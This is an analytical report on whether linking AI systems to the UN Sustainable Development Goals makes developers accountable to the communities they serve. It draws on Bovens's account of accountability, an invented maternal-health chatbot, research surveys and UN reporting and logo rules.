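# AI and the UN Sustainable Development Goals: does invoking the goals make a system accountable to the communities it claims to serve?

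## The Sustainable Development Goals and the meaning of accountability

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims that United Nations member states adopted in September 2015, with a deadline of 2030. They include aims on poverty, hunger, health, clean water, gender equality and climate. Governments wrote the goals for their own use, but the goals have also become a common way to describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is good for. For example, the maker of a program that reads chest X-rays can say that it supports Goal 3, on health, and the maker of a crop forecast can cite Goal 2, on hunger. In this report, an SDG claim is a public statement of this kind.

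Such claims sound like promises, and a broken promise normally gives someone grounds to complain. It is less clear whether an unmet SDG claim does too. That depends on how the goals work and on what makes one party accountable to another.

### How the goals work

The 17 broad goals divide into 169 targets, as Shang (2026) noted in *联合国报告：可持续发展目标进展缓慢*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Countries track the targets with statistics called indicators. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* page gives their number as 234, though the official list has 251 entries because thirteen indicators appear under more than one target. The UN General Assembly adopted this list in July 2017. Statisticians refine it every year, and member states add national and regional indicators.

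Target 3.1 shows how the layers fit together. It calls for fewer than 70 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030. The United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026), the Secretary-General's annual report, puts the figure at 197 in 2023, down from 228 in 2015. To reach 70 in time, the ratio would have to fall by 14.8% a year, far faster than it ever has. The target's second measure, the share of births with a skilled health worker present, rose from 80% to 87% between 2015 and 2025 and is on course for 90%. A project that brought midwives to more births could therefore truthfully cite target 3.1 even while maternal deaths fell much too slowly to meet it.

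In the latest overall count, from July 2026, the United Nations' *Key Messages* (2026) reports that 139 of the targets have enough data to show a trend. Of these, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly, and 15% have fallen below their 2015 level. The Secretary-General's report splits the 36% into 15% on track and 21% making moderate progress, so only about 21 targets are on track. Another 30 lack enough data to show a trend. A year earlier, the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World reported similar figures, with 35% on track or making moderate progress and 18% in reverse.

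The shortfall helps explain why AI appeals to people who work on the goals. Four years remain to meet them, and official development aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. In the same report, the United Nations lists digital technologies and AI among the ways to speed up progress, especially for developing countries.

All of these numbers describe whole populations. Most of the published figures are regional averages of national data, and the United Nations' *Note to the reader* (2026) warns that particular groups and areas within a country may fare very differently. A country can therefore advance on an indicator while one district falls behind. The goals are a political commitment among states, and nothing in the system scores individual AI projects, so when a developer links a product to a goal, that link is the developer's own claim.

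### Who applies the goals to AI

People who build AI for social or environmental ends often call their field "AI for social good" and usually frame it in terms of the SDGs. The field has a UN programme, corporate partners and its own sessions at research conferences.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, leads the UN's work on AI for the SDGs. It has run a summit called AI for Good since 2017, and its *Artificial Intelligence* page gives the programme's goal as finding practical uses of AI that advance the SDGs and spreading them worldwide. ITU also keeps a repository of AI projects that could speed progress towards the goals, and invites anyone working in AI to contribute. *AI for Good-Innovate for Impact*, ITU's collection of project descriptions, reports a trend of aligning each initiative with several goals. It interprets this as a sign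 of a "holistic" approach, but it could equally be because listing another goal requires nothing more of the developer.

In July 2026 ITU added a body of leaders, the AI for Good Global Commission, to the programme. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) named its co-chairs as Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The commission first met in Geneva on 8 July, during a week of events that drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The commission defines its purpose more loosely than the programme does. Its *Strategic Overview* promises practical ways to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability, and does not name the SDGs as its aim. Members meet once a year and issue calls to action,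 according to the commission's *About Us* page.

The commission's membership has drawn criticism. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reported that its 40-odd members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from civil society or academia. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed an open letter of protest, argued that groups working on the ground are the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, planned a rival summit called "Not AI for Good". Access Now's Giulio Coppi complained that the official summit had spent its week on industry's idea of what "good" means. His complaint matters because the goals set ends without specifying who decides whether a given system serves them.

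One long-running corporate example is UN Data Commons for the SDGs, a platform that brings together data on the goals from across the UN system. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, launched it with the UN Statistics Division in September 2023, and the division still links to it in 2026. This is a mild case because the platform is closer to a source of data for AI than to a system that decides who gets a loan or a hospital bed.

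Researchers have taken up the goals as well. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a large annual meeting in the field, gave its 2026 edition a special track on social good. Its *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)* cited the SDGs as an urgent call for action, but also required authors to state which real problem they were tackling, who their partners outside computer science were and how those partners took part. The organisers wanted partners to be "active shapers" of the work, and warned that they would reject papers lacking this information without reading them.

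### What makes someone accountable

The word "accountability" often appears in discussions of the Sustainable Development Goals. The United Nations writes that better data allow countries to "hold themselves accountable". The Secretary-General's report urges partnerships to move "from aspiration to accountability" through clearer metrics, less duplication, better evidence and faster delivery. All of this may be worth having, but neither passage names anyone the countries or partners would have to answer to.

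Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, observed that nobody can be against accountability, and so the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposes a narrower meaning, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these parts must be present.

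The actor is the person or organisation that must answer. Bovens was writing about officials and the institutions of the European Union, but his definition does not require the actor to be a public body. The actor can be hard to identify because of what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. An AI system in a health service might involve the company that trained the model, the charity that adapted it, the ministry that paid for it and the staff who act on its advice, and each can say that the next is responsible.

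The forum is a specific person or body, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a journalist. It must be identifiable, which rules out the public in general, but it need not be the actor's boss, and a court usually isn't. Arrangements such as citizen panels and public reporting come closest to what a community might want. Bovens leaves open how many of these amount to full accountability, because they often lack any power to judge or sanction, and some have no clearly defined forum.

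The actor must also have a duty to explain its conduct to the forum, including its reasons, especially when something has gone wrong. The duty may rest on law or custom, or an organisation may impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit. An SDG commitment therefore does not fail the test merely because it is voluntary. A developer could, for example, bind itself to answer to a village assembly. But the commitment fails if the developer is free to decide whether and how to give an account, and owes that account to nobody in particular.

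The forum must be able to question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was right. An annual report on a project's impact does not meet this requirement if no one is entitled to ask what it leaves out. The forum must then be able to reach a judgement, for example by approving the accounts or condemning a decision.

Scholars disagree about the last part. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require that the actor may also face consequences, because this possibility separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences need not occur, and they need not be penalties. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. A veto, another body's action on the forum's findings, and bad publicity all count. A company that answered hard questions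 from reporters and risked damage to its reputation might therefore barely meet the definition, even if no affected person got anything corrected. The definition is a minimum, and meeting it does not show that an arrangement is useful to the people a system affects.

### A clinic and its patients

An ordinary clinic shows what the definition leaves out. Suppose a clinic puts up a poster supporting Goal 3, and its staff mean it. They are kind, work long hours and want their patients to get well. Patients are right to value these good intentions, but they don't help a patient who has received the wrong medicine and wants to know why.

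The clinic might also be transparent and publish its waiting times and infection rates every month. Bovens treats open information as a precondition of accountability, since a forum can do little without it, but a patient could read every figure and still have nobody to take them to. Or the senior doctor might show responsibility by taking charge of all prescriptions and doing so conscientiously, but the doctor would still be the only judge of that work.

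The patient's position changes once a medical tribunal can hear the complaint. The doctor then has to appear and explain the prescription. The tribunal can ask why nobody checked the patient's record, judge the answer against professional standards and impose a penalty. Even if it clears the doctor, the patient has gained something that no poster or monthly table could provide, because the doctor had to answer to somebody else.

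Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, names the two kinds of accountability that the clinic example separates. Accountability as a virtue is a quality of the actor, a willingness to behave openly, fairly and responsively. Accountability as a mechanism is an arrangement that lets a forum call the actor to account. A clinic can have either one without the other. Bovens values both, and sees the mechanism as a way to keep officials virtuous. He also reports other scholars' worry that organisations under constant scrutiny learn to satisfy their examiners without doing the job any better. A clinic could pass every inspection without its patients getting any healthier, which is a reason to ask for evidence of results as well as answerability.

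Participation is also different from accountability, though the two look alike. If the clinic consults its patients before setting its opening hours, they have a say in advance. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes afterwards, when someone asks the clinic to justify what it did. The IJCAI track requires outside partners to help shape the research, which is participation, but only the reviewers can question the authors and reject the paper. The authors are therefore accountable to a forum, but one that doesn't include the people the research is supposed to help. A project can likewise be fully accountable to its funder without being at all accountable to the community it serves.

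An SDG claim about an AI system therefore raises two questions. The first is whether invoking the goals obliges a developer to explain itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and bring about consequences. If it does not, the second is what other evidence of accountability the developer would need. That evidence would have to show that there is a named forum, a duty the developer cannot drop at will and a way to get a wrong put right. It would also have to show how the project treats people and what it does for them. The charity One World Trust, whose framework Bovens discusses, asks four things of an organisation that wants to be accountable to the people it affects: open information, a part for those people in decisions, honest evaluation against its goals, and a complaints channel that leads to action. A developer can put an SDG logo on a website without having any of these in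 place.

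## Turning an SDG claim into a statement that can be checked

A forum can judge a claim only if some fact could show it to be false. "Our chatbot supports SDG 3" fails this test because Goal 3 covers health at every age, and almost any health product supports it in some sense. The claim stays true whether the chatbot saves lives, has no effect or sends a few patients to the wrong clinic.

To make an SDG claim checkable, the developer has to supply the details it leaves out. Seven are usually enough: the goal, the target under it, the population, the place, the expected change, the comparison and the date. Together they make the claim specific enough to be proved wrong. If a developer can't supply them, the project may still be doing good work, but people outside it can't confirm that.

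### The seven details

In an invented example, a company offers a chatbot that answers pregnant women's questions by text message and urges them to go to hospital when they describe danger signs. The table shows how the company could complete its claim and what a reader would not know without each part.

| Detail | The chatbot's version | What its absence hides |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goal 3, on health | The kind of good on offer |
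| Target | 3.1, on maternal deaths | How small a part of the goal the project touches |
| Population | Pregnant women with access to a phone | The women whom the chatbot cannot reach |
| Place | One named district | The hospitals, languages and laws on which it depends |
| Expected change | Skilled staff attend 85% of users' births, up from 80% | Whether the company promises better care or only more messages |
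| Comparison | Similar women without the chatbot | Improvement that would have come anyway |
| Date | The end of 2028 | Failure, because the benefit can always lie ahead |

Naming a target narrows the claim, because Goal 3 also has targets on road deaths and tobacco, to which a pregnancy chatbot contributes nothing. Even within target 3.1, a project may raise the share of births attended by skilled staff without reducing maternal deaths.

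Developers tend to describe the population as their users, but the affected community is often larger. If the chatbot sends many more women to one small hospital, those without phones may wait longer for a bed. The nurses also have to deal with every false alarm. Making the claim about "women in the district" instead of "our users" would include some of these people.

The company should name the district for accountability as well as measurement, because a reader can then find out which hospital treats the women, which ministry runs it and where a patient could take a complaint. A claim about "mothers in developing countries" doesn't include enough detail to look these up.

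The expected change should be an outcome of a stated size. "One million messages sent" is an output, which the company could achieve even if no woman read them. "Better maternal health" is an outcome, but any improvement, however small, would satisfy it.

The comparison is the easiest detail for developers to leave out unnoticed. Skilled care at birth has become more common worldwide since 2015, so a useless project that started then could have reported steady progress for ten years. Choosing a fair comparison group is a matter for the evidence on outcomes, but developers should at least state in the claim what they intend to compare.

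### Why the official indicator cannot test the claim

Suppose the company prefers the more impressive indicator and says its chatbot will reduce maternal deaths. The fictional district has 20,000 births a year and 200 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, a rate close to the real global average, so about 40 women would die in an average year. The chatbot reaches a quarter of the births, or 5,000. If its users run the same risk as everyone else, 10 of them would die each year without it.

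If the chatbot works very well and prevents 20% of those deaths, it saves two lives a year. That would be a fine result for a text-message service, but it would lower the district's total only from 40 to 38 and its ratio from 200 to 190.

Random variation from year to year can easily mask a change of that size. If deaths average 40 a year and occur independently of one another, the yearly total will fall between 34 and 46 in roughly two years out of three. Without the chatbot, the district would record 38 deaths or fewer in about four years out of ten. If the chatbot lowered the average to 38, the district would still record more than 40 deaths in about one year out of three. A single year's total therefore can't prove a company's claim that the chatbot saves lives or a critic's claim that it doesn't.

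The national indicator is even less sensitive. In a country with a million births a year and the same ratio, two fewer deaths would lower the figure from 200 to 199.8. The indicator is also published late. The Secretary-General's report for 2026 gives the world's maternal deaths for 2023.

Collecting data for longer would not help much. Researchers often design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Such a study would need about 175,000 births with the chatbot and as many without it to detect a 20% cut in deaths. At 5,000 births a year, the company would need 35 years.

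These calculations are also favorable to the company because they assume that users are typical. The women who sign up may be younger, richer or closer to a hospital than the rest. If so, fewer than 10 of them would have died without the chatbot, and it could prevent fewer deaths.

The chatbot may still be useful, but maternal deaths are too rare, and too indirectly linked to text messages, to show its effect in one district. Target 3.1's other indicator, the share of births attended by skilled staff, is a better measure. If that share rose from 80% to 85% of the district's 5,000 births a year, skilled staff would attend 250 more births in a single year. Chance alone would rarely change the number by more than about 60.

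The company could then claim that by the end of 2028 skilled staff will attend 85% of its users' births in the district, compared with 80% among similar women without the chatbot. Unlike "supports SDG 3", this claim could be proved wrong. To claim that the chatbot saves lives, the company would need separate evidence, because a skilled midwife can prevent a death from bleeding only if she has drugs and blood to hand.

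### How often researchers name a place

Published research rarely includes the fourth detail. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) examined 112 papers on AI agents for social good, published from 2015 to 2026, with 71% appearing in 2023 or later. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over time, for example by making plans, coordinating people or using software tools.

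The team searched four academic search services with queries for each of the 17 goals and found 177 candidate papers. It dropped 65, mostly because they did not describe an agent. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, used the title and abstract to label every candidate on eight features: its subject area, its SDGs, the type of agent, how independently the agent acts, its purpose, how the researchers evaluated it, whether anyone had deployed it, and where.

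One author then labelled 50 papers without seeing the models' answers, and the team used those labels wherever it had them. For the remaining papers, it used the answer from whichever model had agreed more closely with the author on that feature. The team also checked by hand whether each of the 112 papers specified a location.

Of the 112 papers, 82 gave no location, 16 gave a very broad one, such as "global", and only 14 named a particular country, city, region or population. Nemkova and colleagues treat "global" as a stronger claim than giving no location, because a system meant to improve government everywhere would have to suit every legal system.

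Few of the systems had been tried with the people they were meant to serve. Only 28 papers reported any test or deployment. Of these, 23 reported a small-scale test, which could be anything from a study with recruited volunteers to a small pilot, and five reported use in the field. Another 79 papers went no further than a concept or a simulation. A simulation can show only that the agents coordinate well with one another, which is no evidence that a community is better off. It is still a reasonable place to start, because it would be reckless to try an untested agent on disaster victims.

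The study's main finding is that papers on institutional and social goals, which include education, work, inequality and justice, were less likely to give any location than papers on other goals. Six of 47 did so (13%), compared with 14 of 38 papers on health and welfare, Goals 1 to 3 (37%), and 10 of 25 on physical and ecological goals such as water, energy, cities and climate (40%). Goal 16, on peace, justice and strong institutions, was the most common goal, with 39 papers, of which five gave a location.

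Nemkova and colleagues call this "moral abstraction". In their view, researchers treat good institutions as if they worked the same way everywhere, although a court or a benefits office depends heavily on local law and politics. Another, more ordinary explanation may be that health and climate researchers often start from local data and mention where it came from, while someone who sketches an agent for fairer government may have no data at all. Either way, the reader cannot tell whom the system would affect.

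The contrast holds in every regrouping the study tested, as long as broad locations such as "Sub-Saharan Africa" count. It also holds among the 49 papers that carry a single goal. When only concrete places count, the contrast looks larger but is less robust. None of the 47 institutional papers named a concrete place, compared with six in the health group and three in the ecological one. These counts total nine, but the text gives 14 without explaining the difference. Moving Goal 11, on cities, into the institutional group shrank the gap to a size that chance could plausibly produce.

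A paper with several goals went to the group of its lowest-numbered goal, so a paper on both health and justice counts as a health paper. That may be why one of the 39 papers on Goal 16 names a concrete place while the institutional group contains none that do. It is safer to say that papers on institutions name places less often, since the claim that they never do rests on very few cases.

Another limit of the survey is that the models read only titles and abstracts, so a paper that first names its district on the second page would count as having no location. Nemkova and colleagues accept this, and say they measured how researchers present their work in public, which is what funders and other readers see first. The deployment figures are less reliable than the location figures. Each model's deployment labels matched the human's on 70% of a 50-paper sample that the researchers had filled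 with difficult cases. Agreement across the whole set was probably better, but 28 is best read as an approximate number.

More important for accountability, none of the eight features recorded whether affected people took part in a project or could get a wrong put right. The survey therefore does not show how many of the 112 systems had a complaints procedure or a community board. It shows only that most of the papers do not identify up front the community to which anyone would be accountable. The survey also criticises the field for documenting its failures poorly. That may well be true, but the survey did not code for it either, and an abstract is unlikely to list failures.

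They end by proposing that papers report five things: the setting and affected community, the social claim and its evidence, the role of stakeholders, the reasons for the system's design and independence, and its limitations. The items on stakeholders and design go beyond a checkable claim, because they cover who oversees the system and how people can contest what it does. But the proposal does not ask for a comparison or a date, so a paper could meet it in full and still make a promise with no deadline.

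### Who decides which goal a system serves

Developers usually choose which goals to link to their projects. ITU and 52 other UN bodies counted 729 AI projects across the UN system in 2024, up from 406 a year earlier. According to *UN Activities on AI Report 2024*, a summary by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, 84% of the projects linked their work to particular goals, and most of those linked it to more than one.

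Companies make such lists too. *AI in Action*, a brief for Google (Hoyer Gosselink, Brandt and colleagues, 2024), matches examples of AI to all 17 goals. Some matches are close, such as satellite images that reveal deforestation under Goal 15 (life on land). Others are loose, such as chatbots that offer mental health support "to individuals in need" under Goal 5 (gender equality). That entry does not mention women, and the chatbots would fit Goal 3 (health) at least as well.

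Outsiders who try to match papers to goals more carefully still disagree. In the survey of AI agents, two language models received the same instructions and abstracts. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.60 on the goals and 0.79 on the type of agent a paper described. On average, the goals that both models chose made up about two-thirds of those that either one chose. The main score for the goals excludes Goal 17, on partnerships, because an abstract gives so little information for judging it. The survey reports no human check of the goal labels, so we don't know whether people would have agreed with either model.

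Some of this disagreement arises because the goals overlap. An app that helps poor farmers predict drought could belong under poverty, hunger, water or climate. But much of the disagreement arises because labellers have very different standards for what counts as a link to a goal.

One option is to accept only projects that already operate. A public database built between July 2018 and November 2020 took this approach, with five conditions for inclusion. A project had to address at least one goal, whether or not it said so, use real AI, and have run in the field for at least six months. It also had to have some record of a positive impact and little or no evidence of harmful side effects. The compilers excluded projects that companies ran alone with wholly proprietary systems. They found 108 projects, with at least one for every goal and the most for Goal 3.

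These conditions exclude the prototypes and simulations that fill the survey of AI agents, but they are easier to meet than they sound. A website or newspaper article could serve as the record of impact, so a project might qualify through its own publicity. The last condition also favors projects that nobody has examined, because harm leaves no evidence if nobody looks for it. For an SDG claim, the relevant place is where a project's effects fall, which may not be where it is based. Of the 28 climate projects in the database, only four were based in South America and most of the rest were in richer countries, but one run from Britain tracks forests all over the world.

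Another choice is how long a chain of causes to allow. A program that spots crop disease in time to save a harvest has a direct effect on hunger. An indirect effect reaches one goal through another, as when AI makes firms more productive, the economy grows (Goal 8), and poverty falls (Goal 1). Long chains like this one can connect AI to almost anything, including harm. If the profits from that growth go to a handful of companies, inequality may widen and set back Goal 10. A developer who claims credit for the fall in poverty ought to answer for any resulting rise in inequality too.

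Whether an SDG claim is true can also depend on scale. A tutoring program may help the pupils of one school and still widen the gap between countries if its makers produce it only in the languages of the most profitable markets. A claim that the program advances Goal 4, on education for all, might then be false even though a claim about the school would be true. This is another reason to insist that anyone making an SDG claim name the population it covers.

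An SDG claim may also credit AI with a benefit it didn't produce. Mobile phones have brought banking to many people who had no access to a branch, but a phone can transfer money without AI. Similarly, if sending every woman the same plain text reminders got just as many of them to hospital as the pregnancy chatbot did, the AI would have added nothing to Goal 3. A demanding reader would ask the company to compare its chatbot with those reminders as well as with no service.

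These choices can change the answer completely. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, a systematic review from 2026, covers uses of AI that people had taken up and the goals those uses directly affected. About 44% of the uses served Goal 9, on industry and innovation, and 27% served health. None directly affected poverty, gender equality, clean water, energy or life on land. Goal 16 accounted for about 6% of the uses, and the database of working projects has fewer than five projects for it, yet it was the favourite goal of researchers who write about AI agents. The difference is partly due to what each group set out to count, but it still suggests that Goal 16 attracts far more proposals than working systems.

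### Where the "80% of the goals" figure comes from

The most famous number comes from Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020), who used the loosest standard. Their paper, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, concluded that AI could help achieve 134 of the 169 targets (79%) and could hinder 59 (35%). Those counts add up to 193, so at least 24 targets are on both lists. Target 1.1, on extreme poverty, is one of them. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, but it may also shut poor people out of work by raising the qualifications that employers demand.

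The ten authors served as their own panel of experts. They assembled the team through their "extended networks", according to *Using the Sustainable Development Goals to understand and guide AI*, an article about the project. They divided the goals among themselves and searched the literature for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each target. For each goal, a colleague who had not worked on it then reviewed the findings, and they discussed them until they agreed.

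These ten people accepted a single published study, even one describing a laboratory experiment, as enough to establish a link, though they found several studies for nearly every target. The figure of 134 is therefore the number of targets for which they found at least one acceptable source on a possible benefit. It does not measure how large the benefit would be, how likely it is or who would receive it. The same rule applies to the 59 targets with possible harms, and a target may be missing from that list because nobody had studied the harms.

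The count also depends on judgement. In a preprint under the same title, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019) put the numbers at 128 and 58. The final version, published eight months later, added four economic and two social targets to the positive list. It also replaced a textbook definition of AI with a list of capabilities, such as perception and prediction. The change in the count is small, but it shows that another team reading the same literature might have reached a different total.

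Vinuesa and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the quality of the evidence. They gave a link full weight if the best study behind it used strong methods and data that could apply elsewhere, three-quarters if the data were of limited reach, half if the evidence was anecdotal and a quarter if it was purely theoretical or speculative. The positive share then fell from 79% to 71%, and the negative share from 35% to 23%. The negative share fell more because the evidence of harm was weaker, which doesn't mean the harm was smaller. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good news, and that damage may take longer to show. They also note that many of the positive studies came from laboratories, prototypes or small datasets.

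The study is a reasonable map of where AI might be useful, though it predates today's chatbots and AI agents. The trouble began when others shortened its conclusion. In September 2024 the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed, told a meeting on AI that "recent studies" showed it could help accelerate nearly 80% of the SDGs. The published text, *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, does not identify the studies. In July 2026 the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page gave the same figure, also without a source.

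The figure very probably comes from Vinuesa and colleagues, although neither UN text cites them. Their 79% rounds to 80%, and UN bodies knew the study. *Event Highlights Potential of Artificial Intelligence in Enabling SDGs*, a report by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes an ITU event in February 2023 at which Vinuesa spoke. ITU's page for the event gave both of the study's numbers, 134 and 59. In May 2024 Hoyer Gosselink and colleagues credited the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs with finding that AI could enable "134 or 79%" of the targets, matching Vinuesa's figures, though they gave the total as 179 targets instead of 169. There is no sign that anyone in the UN system reached 80% another way, though it is possible.

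If this is the source, the UN texts report a different finding. Vinuesa and colleagues counted targets, while the UN texts refer to goals. Counting goals would have given 100%, because they found some possible benefit under all 17. The UN claim also omits the 59 targets that AI might hinder, though both texts warn elsewhere that AI could deepen inequality. Readers told that AI can "accelerate" 80% of the goals will naturally think of measured progress, but Vinuesa and colleagues asked whether anyone had published evidence of a possible link.

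The 80% figure supplies only the first of the seven details, and only loosely. It can't help the company with the chatbot. According to at least one study, AI might reduce maternal deaths somewhere, but that doesn't show whether this chatbot will get more women in this district to a midwife by the end of 2028. By October 2026 the United Nations had removed the percentage from its page, which now refers only to "helping to accelerate" the goals.

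## What the UN framework asks, and whether invoking the goals changes conduct

Even a checkable claim needs somebody to check it. Someone has to ask in 2029 whether the company behind the pregnancy chatbot kept its promise about skilled care at birth, and to hear from the users for whom things went wrong. The UN is the obvious candidate, because the company took its goal from the UN.

A hypothetical complaint helps test this. A pregnant woman in the district texts the chatbot about a bad headache and blurred vision, which are danger signs late in pregnancy. The chatbot tells her to rest, so she stays home and becomes seriously ill. She recovers and wants the company to explain the answer and fix the system.

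### What governments promised and what they asked of companies

The goals are part of the UN General Assembly's *Transforming our world* (2015), better known as the 2030 Agenda. Governments wrote it in the first person, and they "commit", "resolve" and "pledge" to act themselves but mostly invite businesses to contribute. In paragraph 67, they "call upon all businesses to apply their creativity and innovation" to development problems. In paragraph 89, they call upon the outside groups that take part in UN reviews to report on their own contribution.

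Paragraph 28 is firmer. It states that businesses, along with governments and individuals, "must contribute to changing unsustainable consumption and production patterns", but it does not say who decides whether a particular company has done so. Paragraph 67 also mentions labour rights and environmental and health standards, citing the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but it commits governments, rather than businesses, to protecting them.

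Under paragraph 73 of the Agenda, the review of progress will "promote accountability to our citizens". The actor here is a government and the forum is its own people, so the woman might ask her health ministry why it let the chatbot into the district. The Agenda gives her no procedure for doing so, so whether the ministry has to answer depends on her country's laws.

Elsewhere, the 2030 Agenda uses "accountable" and "accountability" as vaguely as the UN's later reports do. Goal 17 has a heading called "Data, monitoring and accountability", but both targets under it are about statistics. In paragraph 76, governments promise a "transparent and accountable scaling-up" of work with companies on new kinds of data, including satellite observation, but don't say who the partners would answer to.

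In paragraph 70, governments set up a Technology Facilitation Mechanism, made up of a team drawn from UN agencies, an online platform that lists existing projects, and a two-day annual forum. ITU was one of the team's first members. The forum is meant to identify needs and gaps, introduce partners to one another and help technology spread. A developer can find a customer there, but nobody there will investigate the chatbot for the woman.

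### Governments review themselves

Paragraph 74 makes the review of progress "voluntary and country-led". A government that chooses to take part collects its data, writes a national report and presents it at the High-level Political Forum, an annual UN meeting in New York. The UN General Assembly wanted these reviews to draw on contributions from indigenous peoples, civil society and the private sector. Paragraph 84 also makes the reviews voluntary and state-led, and in practice countries present reports about themselves. It does list the private sector among those whom the reviews will "include", which could suggest that the forum might examine a company.

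Nearly all countries have presented voluntary national reviews. The United Nations' *UN forum concludes with renewed commitment to accelerate action* (2026) counts 437 reviews by 190 countries since 2016, with 36 presented in July 2026. The reviews give journalists and campaigners something to quote, but even a frank one would probably not mention a particular chatbot used in one district.

Some governments also insist that the framework is voluntary. At the close of the 2026 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026* (2026), Iran repeated that the Agenda is voluntary. Paraguay added that the reviews are too, and that states produce them as an exercise of their sovereign rights.

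Some countries have involved people outside the national government. Norway set up a national citizens' panel, Switzerland built a platform on which hundreds of experts and outside organisations assess progress, and Mozambique carried out local reviews in six territories. A local review might well be the woman's best chance to raise her case, since health officials could hear about the chatbot there. But the review would cover the government's work, and the company would have no duty to attend.

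Outsiders can also speak at the forum in New York. In July 2026 the Women's Major Group, which represents women's organisations there, argued that energy and housing policies exclude women by design. Sam Fankuchen, the head of the company Golden, urged policymakers to recognise AI as a "leapfrogging technology". Neither speaker was required to defend a product or able to make anyone else defend one.

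### The indicator that counts company reports

Of the SDG targets, Target 12.6 deals most directly with company conduct. Under it, governments aim to "encourage companies, especially large and transnational companies" to adopt sustainable practices and report on them. Its indicator is the number of companies that publish sustainability information. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) describes this target and indicator as the only ones that specifically monitor the practices of private companies.

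To measure progress on target 12.6, UN Trade and Development and the UN Environment Programme search commercial databases for company reports that cover a minimum list of topics, such as energy use, greenhouse gases, staff training, corruption and labour practices. Effects on local communities appear only in a longer "advanced" list, as do details of how the company engaged with stakeholders. A company's report can therefore count towards the target without describing how its products affect the people who live with them.

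The minimum list includes "key impacts, risks, opportunities", and a conscientious chatbot company might report bad medical advice under that heading. But the company decides which impacts are key. The UN bodies check random samples of reports against the list, which can show that a report covers a topic but not that the information is true. They also plan to record how many reports an outside party has verified, though as of July 2024 they had not decided which verification standards to accept.

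### Permission to use the logo

Many readers come across the goals as a coloured wheel or a row of square icons on a website. Under the United Nations' *Guidelines for the use of the SDG logo* (2023), using these graphics does not imply UN endorsement of an organisation, its products or its plans, although they can look like a seal of approval. The UN also accepts no responsibility or liability for what the organisation does.

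The rules for using the goals' graphics depend on the purpose. Anyone may use them to inform people without asking permission. The United Nations lists presentations and annual reports as examples of this use, and asks users to print a statement that it has not approved the content. An organisation that puts the wheel or the full logo beside its own logo must add a sentence saying that it supports the goals. Fundraising and commercial uses need permission in advance and a licence. Nobody may use the graphics for self-promotion or personal financial gain, or make them part of their own logo.

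The United Nations has loosened its rules on business use of the SDG logo. Its *Guidelines for the use of the SDG logo* (2017) prohibited use for "any commercial or personal financial gain". The 2023 version dropped the word "commercial" from that ban and allowed commercial use under licence, as long as the use promotes the goals to a wider audience.

A UN official might look at a particular product only when someone applies for a licence. An applicant who wants to use the icons on merchandise or products has to specify how those products fit the goals. A department that handles communications checks this written explanation before the product goes on sale, but it does not test the chatbot's advice or interview pregnant women. The guidelines set no penalty for misuse and no procedure for complaints about a licence holder.

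The rules on permission cover graphics, so a company can write "our chatbot supports SDG 3" in plain text without a licence.

### The Global Compact and its power to expel

Companies that want a closer tie to the UN can join the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative whose members pledge to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Unlike the rest of the framework, the Compact is made up of companies and other organisations instead of states, and it can remove members.

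Reporting is the duty that members can most easily breach. The UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy* of March 2024 requires every business member to file an annual statement of support from its top executive, along with either a completed questionnaire on the ten principles and the SDGs or a sustainability report. The Compact publishes these submissions but does not grade them. Its *Communication on Progress Questionnaire* for 2026 involves "no scoring or ranking", and the Compact's *Our Integrity Measures* states that the initiative has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor members' performance.

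The Compact publicly labels a company "non-communicating" if it misses the 31 July deadline. If the company still hasn't filed by the end of the year, the Compact removes it from the list, on 1 January 2027 for the current round, according to Consultancy.eu's *Submitting the Communication on Progress to the UNGC*. By October 2009, the Compact had removed 1,005 companies for not reporting, according to Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*. But a company that files an unimpressive report on time avoids both the label and removal.

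Expulsion for bad conduct is much harder to bring about. Anyone can write to the Compact's office about a member, so the woman could complain if the chatbot's maker had joined, but she would need to allege "systematic or egregious" abuse of the Compact's aims and principles. FIDH's *What is the Global Compact?*, a guide from an international federation of human rights groups, gives examples including severe environmental damage, gross corruption and violations of people's rights in war. One wrong answer about a headache would almost certainly not qualify, but a pattern of wrong answers that the company knew about and hid might.

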